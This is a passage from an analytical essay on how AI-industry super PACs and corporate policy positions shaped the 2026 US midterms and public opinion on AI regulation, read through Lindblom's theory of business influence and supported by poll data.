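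Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said the reason was that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Both explanations are plausible, and either would lead to the same strategy.

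Miller and colleagues read the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Several winners had campaigned against data centres, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. However, Democrats gained almost everywhere that year, including where AI was not a major theme. In July, Axios had judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that no candidates were clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and it is unclear from the results whether that had changed by November.

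### Advertisements that left out AI

Most of the advertisements that journalists have described did not argue about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention it. Leading the Future funded an advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". ArcaMax quotes similar advertisements by Public First's committees for a Republican whom Trump had praised and for a Democrat who stood up to "big pharma".

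*How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) describes an advertisement in the campaign against Bores that attacked him for having worked at the technology company Palantir, because it supplies the immigration enforcement agency. A co-founder of Palantir was among the backers of the network that paid for the advertisement. Bores said he had left the company over its contract with the agency. A Manhattan voter who turned against him for this reason was not expressing an opinion about AI safety, and may have wanted the regulation he wrote.

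One exception was Build American AI, an offshoot that Leading the Future set up to run advertisements about policy itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the offshoot would argue for federal rather than state rules. This is closer to what the American doctors did in 1949, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the advertisements' effect on opinion.

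An advertisement that never mentions AI can do little to change what people want done about AI, but it can change who sits in Congress. In the model, that lowers responsiveness, *r*, and leaves *s* unchanged. The donors seem to have concluded that electing friendly politicians was easier than making voters friendlier to the industry, which is some evidence that they had only weak influence on public opinion.

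Leaving out the subject of AI could still serve Lindblom's version of circularity, in which business benefits when a question never comes up. If so, it did not work very well. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026. AI was still far behind inflation, at 61 percent, so a politician could ignore voters' views on AI and keep most of their support.

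The candidates were also free to depart from their sponsors' views. McAdams called for federal guardrails after he won. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida with over $2 million, came out in favour of state regulation. But as NDTV Profit points out, an industry that mainly wants to block laws needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them, because a bill must get through both houses and past the president.

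### What the companies disagree about

Lindblom predicted that firms would argue in public about secondary issues but agree on the grand ones, such as private enterprise and corporate autonomy. AI companies do argue in public.

- **Federal or state rules.** Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of state laws, while Public First supports candidates who would let states keep their powers.
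- **Pace.** Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for coordination to control the speed of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Days later, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.
- **Liability.** Developers have split over this since at least 2024, when OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic harms that Musk supported.

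Whether the federal government or a state such as California writes the rules is clearly a secondary issue in Lindblom's sense, and the public is less divided over it than the companies are. In the advocacy group AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let them act until Congress does. The 52 percent in the Annenberg survey who wanted the federal government to take the lead may hold much the same view, since people can want federal leadership and still let states regulate.

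Liability determines who pays for an accident but leaves the companies private and free to decide what to build. Pace is harder to classify. Corporate autonomy normally covers how fast a company develops a product, so a public dispute about pace counts somewhat against Lindblom. But the dispute was over whether companies should coordinate a slowdown and let outside evaluators in, and both sides assumed that private companies would keep building the technology.

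The firms agree on that assumption. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI". Neither network's stated programme included public ownership of the most powerful models, a lasting ban on building them, or a citizens' vote on whether to build them. These are grand issues by any reasonable reading of Lindblom, and they are the issues on which nobody with comparable money funded the other side.

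The public mostly agrees with the firms here too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. As with private enterprise in 1977, the agreement alone does not show whether people reached this view themselves or absorbed it from companies and politicians.

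On one question, data centres, people went beyond what the industry offered. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict them. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters supported local bans on data centres, but support fell when the pollster offered an alternative.

### The rules that companies endorsed

By September 2026, AI companies were asking for some regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters, although its president co-funded a network that opposed most of the existing rules. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. No court can enforce the accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, the Associated Press reported.

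Developers also endorsed California's SB 813. The original 2025 bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Outside inspection is a real constraint, but developers who accepted it would have received legal protection that many companies would have valued.

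One reading is that the firms yielded to public opinion. People were already worried in 2023, support for regulation rose during 2026, and the companies then accepted outside auditors they had not previously been required to admit. Outside auditors are also close to what people say they want. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 21 percent chose AI companies.

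The other reading is that the firms stopped opposing rules so that they could decide what the rules would be. The accord offers much less than the public asks for. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65 percent of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard and Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In most surveys, an agency and a voluntary auditor would both count as "more regulation".

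Support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative. A company can therefore weaken support for a strict remedy by getting a moderate one into the debate, without changing anybody's values. This is not necessarily manipulative, since many people may have chosen the ban only because the question offered no other protection. It becomes a problem if companies decide which alternatives people hear about. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its choice of alternatives deserves the same scrutiny.

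If the firms yielded to the public, public opinion should have stayed where it was. If they set the range of remedies, public opinion should now move towards their position, with fewer people asking for an agency or required review. The accord has not yet satisfied people. In the USC survey, taken in October after the signing, 76 percent said the government was doing too little. But USC has no earlier figure for the same question, and a month is too short for a new idea of what is realistic to spread.

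Dated drafts of the accord and the bill would show who proposed each provision and what the companies had removed. A company that had wanted voluntary audits since 2024 did not yield to the public by agreeing to them in 2026. If firms offer the same terms in countries where few people worry about AI, public pressure probably did not produce them.

Researchers could also test the second reading directly by telling a random half of a survey sample about the accord, then asking everyone whether the government should review new models before release. If the people who heard about the accord were less likely to say yes, a voluntary promise would be reducing demand for a binding law. One version of the survey should describe the accord accurately, including that nobody can enforce it, and a second should describe it in the companies' own words.
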